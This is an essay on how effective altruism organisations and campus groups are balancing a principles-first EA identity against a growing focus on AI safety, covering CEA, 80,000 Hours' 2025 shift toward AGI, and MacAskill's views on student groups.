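Some of the movement's leading organisations have considered giving up on a single EA identity. *Update on cause area focus working group* records that three of eight respondents wanted to replace EA Global, the movement's main conference series, with cause-specific conferences, while the other five disagreed. In August 2024, CEA settled on what it calls a "principles-first" approach. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), Robinson wrote that EA is larger than any one of its causes, and that its value lies in asking how best to help others and in the tools for answering. The four principles are to help those who need it most even if they are distant or unlike oneself, to care about how many are helped, to look for the truth instead of defending one's side, and to accept that time spent on one problem is time taken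 from another.

Robinson's view implies that an EA student group should stay open to every cause, whether or not the campus has an AI safety club. Robinson thought that cause-specific work was valuable too, and that there should be both kinds. A reader of Robinson's post argued that nobody should judge community builders by which causes their members choose, and that funders who want to recruit people to work on existential risk should say so openly.

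The approach doesn't protect a group from becoming mostly about AI. At CEA's main conferences in 2023, a third of the sessions on the three main stages weren't tied to any cause. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, although he sometimes worried that this could go too far. One reason was that CEA partly defers to people who have thought a lot about priorities. He acknowledged that this could create an echo chamber, since a survey of leaders who favour existential risk can justify inviting more such leaders to the next survey.

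Robinson's career is an argument for keeping EA groups even if AI is the most important problem. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but without success. Robinson regarded worrying about AI as a delusion of privileged technology workers. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career helping others as much as he could, not because of any particular cause. He later changed his mind about AI after many hours of talking to people who worried about it but shared his values, many of them vegans who gave away 10% of their income. An AI safety club would probably never have reached him. He is only one person, and now has a professional interest in the conclusion, but most campuses have students like him.

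In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025), which had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, decided to put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It thought AGI might plausibly exist by 2030, though the announcement on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gave a looser date, within the next decade. The organisation would keep its existing articles online, but would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing such jobs.

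An EA group that used to send everyone to 80,000 Hours for career advice now needs other sources for members who want to work on animal welfare or global health. 80,000 Hours pointed to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It didn't regard an EA education as obsolete, because it still wanted people in AI to think in EA's terms, especially in jobs where they could do great harm by accident, such as jobs at AI companies.

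Rocky, a reader of the announcement, was excited about the new work but wanted it to have a new name, so that a lean version of the old 80,000 Hours could keep serving every cause. A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the organisation had to decide how to use its existing staff and wanted to be honest about what they believed. Organisers of an EA group who all think AI comes first can say the same. But 80,000 Hours could leave other causes to other organisations, and a campus rarely has a second EA group. If a campus's only group copied 80,000 Hours, it would keep its name but stop preparing sessions on malaria, the outcome Barnes's commenters feared.

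MacAskill's view has changed as the clubs have separated. In a 2023 comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he argued for a separate AI safety movement and feared that "AI safety will end up eating EA". One reply said it was backwards to protect EA by taking money and time away from its growth. By October 2025, AI safety had its own institutions, and MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety student groups were "often displacing EA groups". He thought this was probably a mistake, at least in extent, though he said he didn't know the details of local groups.

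His main reason was timing. A typical member is about 20 and needs some three years before contributing much to AI safety, so a student recruited in 2025 would start in 2028 at best. On the same estimate, a student who joins in autumn 2026 would start in 2029. If AI becomes dangerous before students are ready, they will be too late to help. If it takes longer, they can help with other problems that he thinks far fewer people are preparing for, such as the use of AI to seize political power, or how humans should treat AI systems that may have interests of their own. He also thought that university is a rare period when people have time to explore strange new ideas in depth.

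The strongest reply MacAskill had heard was that interest in AI safety is booming, and a campus with only an EA group will miss out on that interest. He took this seriously and said the answer depends on the group. His best guess was that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, that AI safety groups should cover more of these neglected problems, and that the two groups should hold many shared events on them.

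This plan would give the EA group a role that no technical club has taken, but it might drive away the students whom Barnes's commenters worried about. MacAskill wanted perhaps half of EA's public discussion to be about preparing for advanced AI, and a student who came for global health might not care whether the talk is about political power or alignment. One reader replied that much of EA's success still comes from people working steadily on older causes. GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health, had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy.

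Shared events also need both groups to agree, and most of the AI safety organisers who voted at the 2024 workshop opposed even joint socials with the EA club. They might be more willing to hold a joint lecture on AI and the concentration of power, which would serve their own members too.
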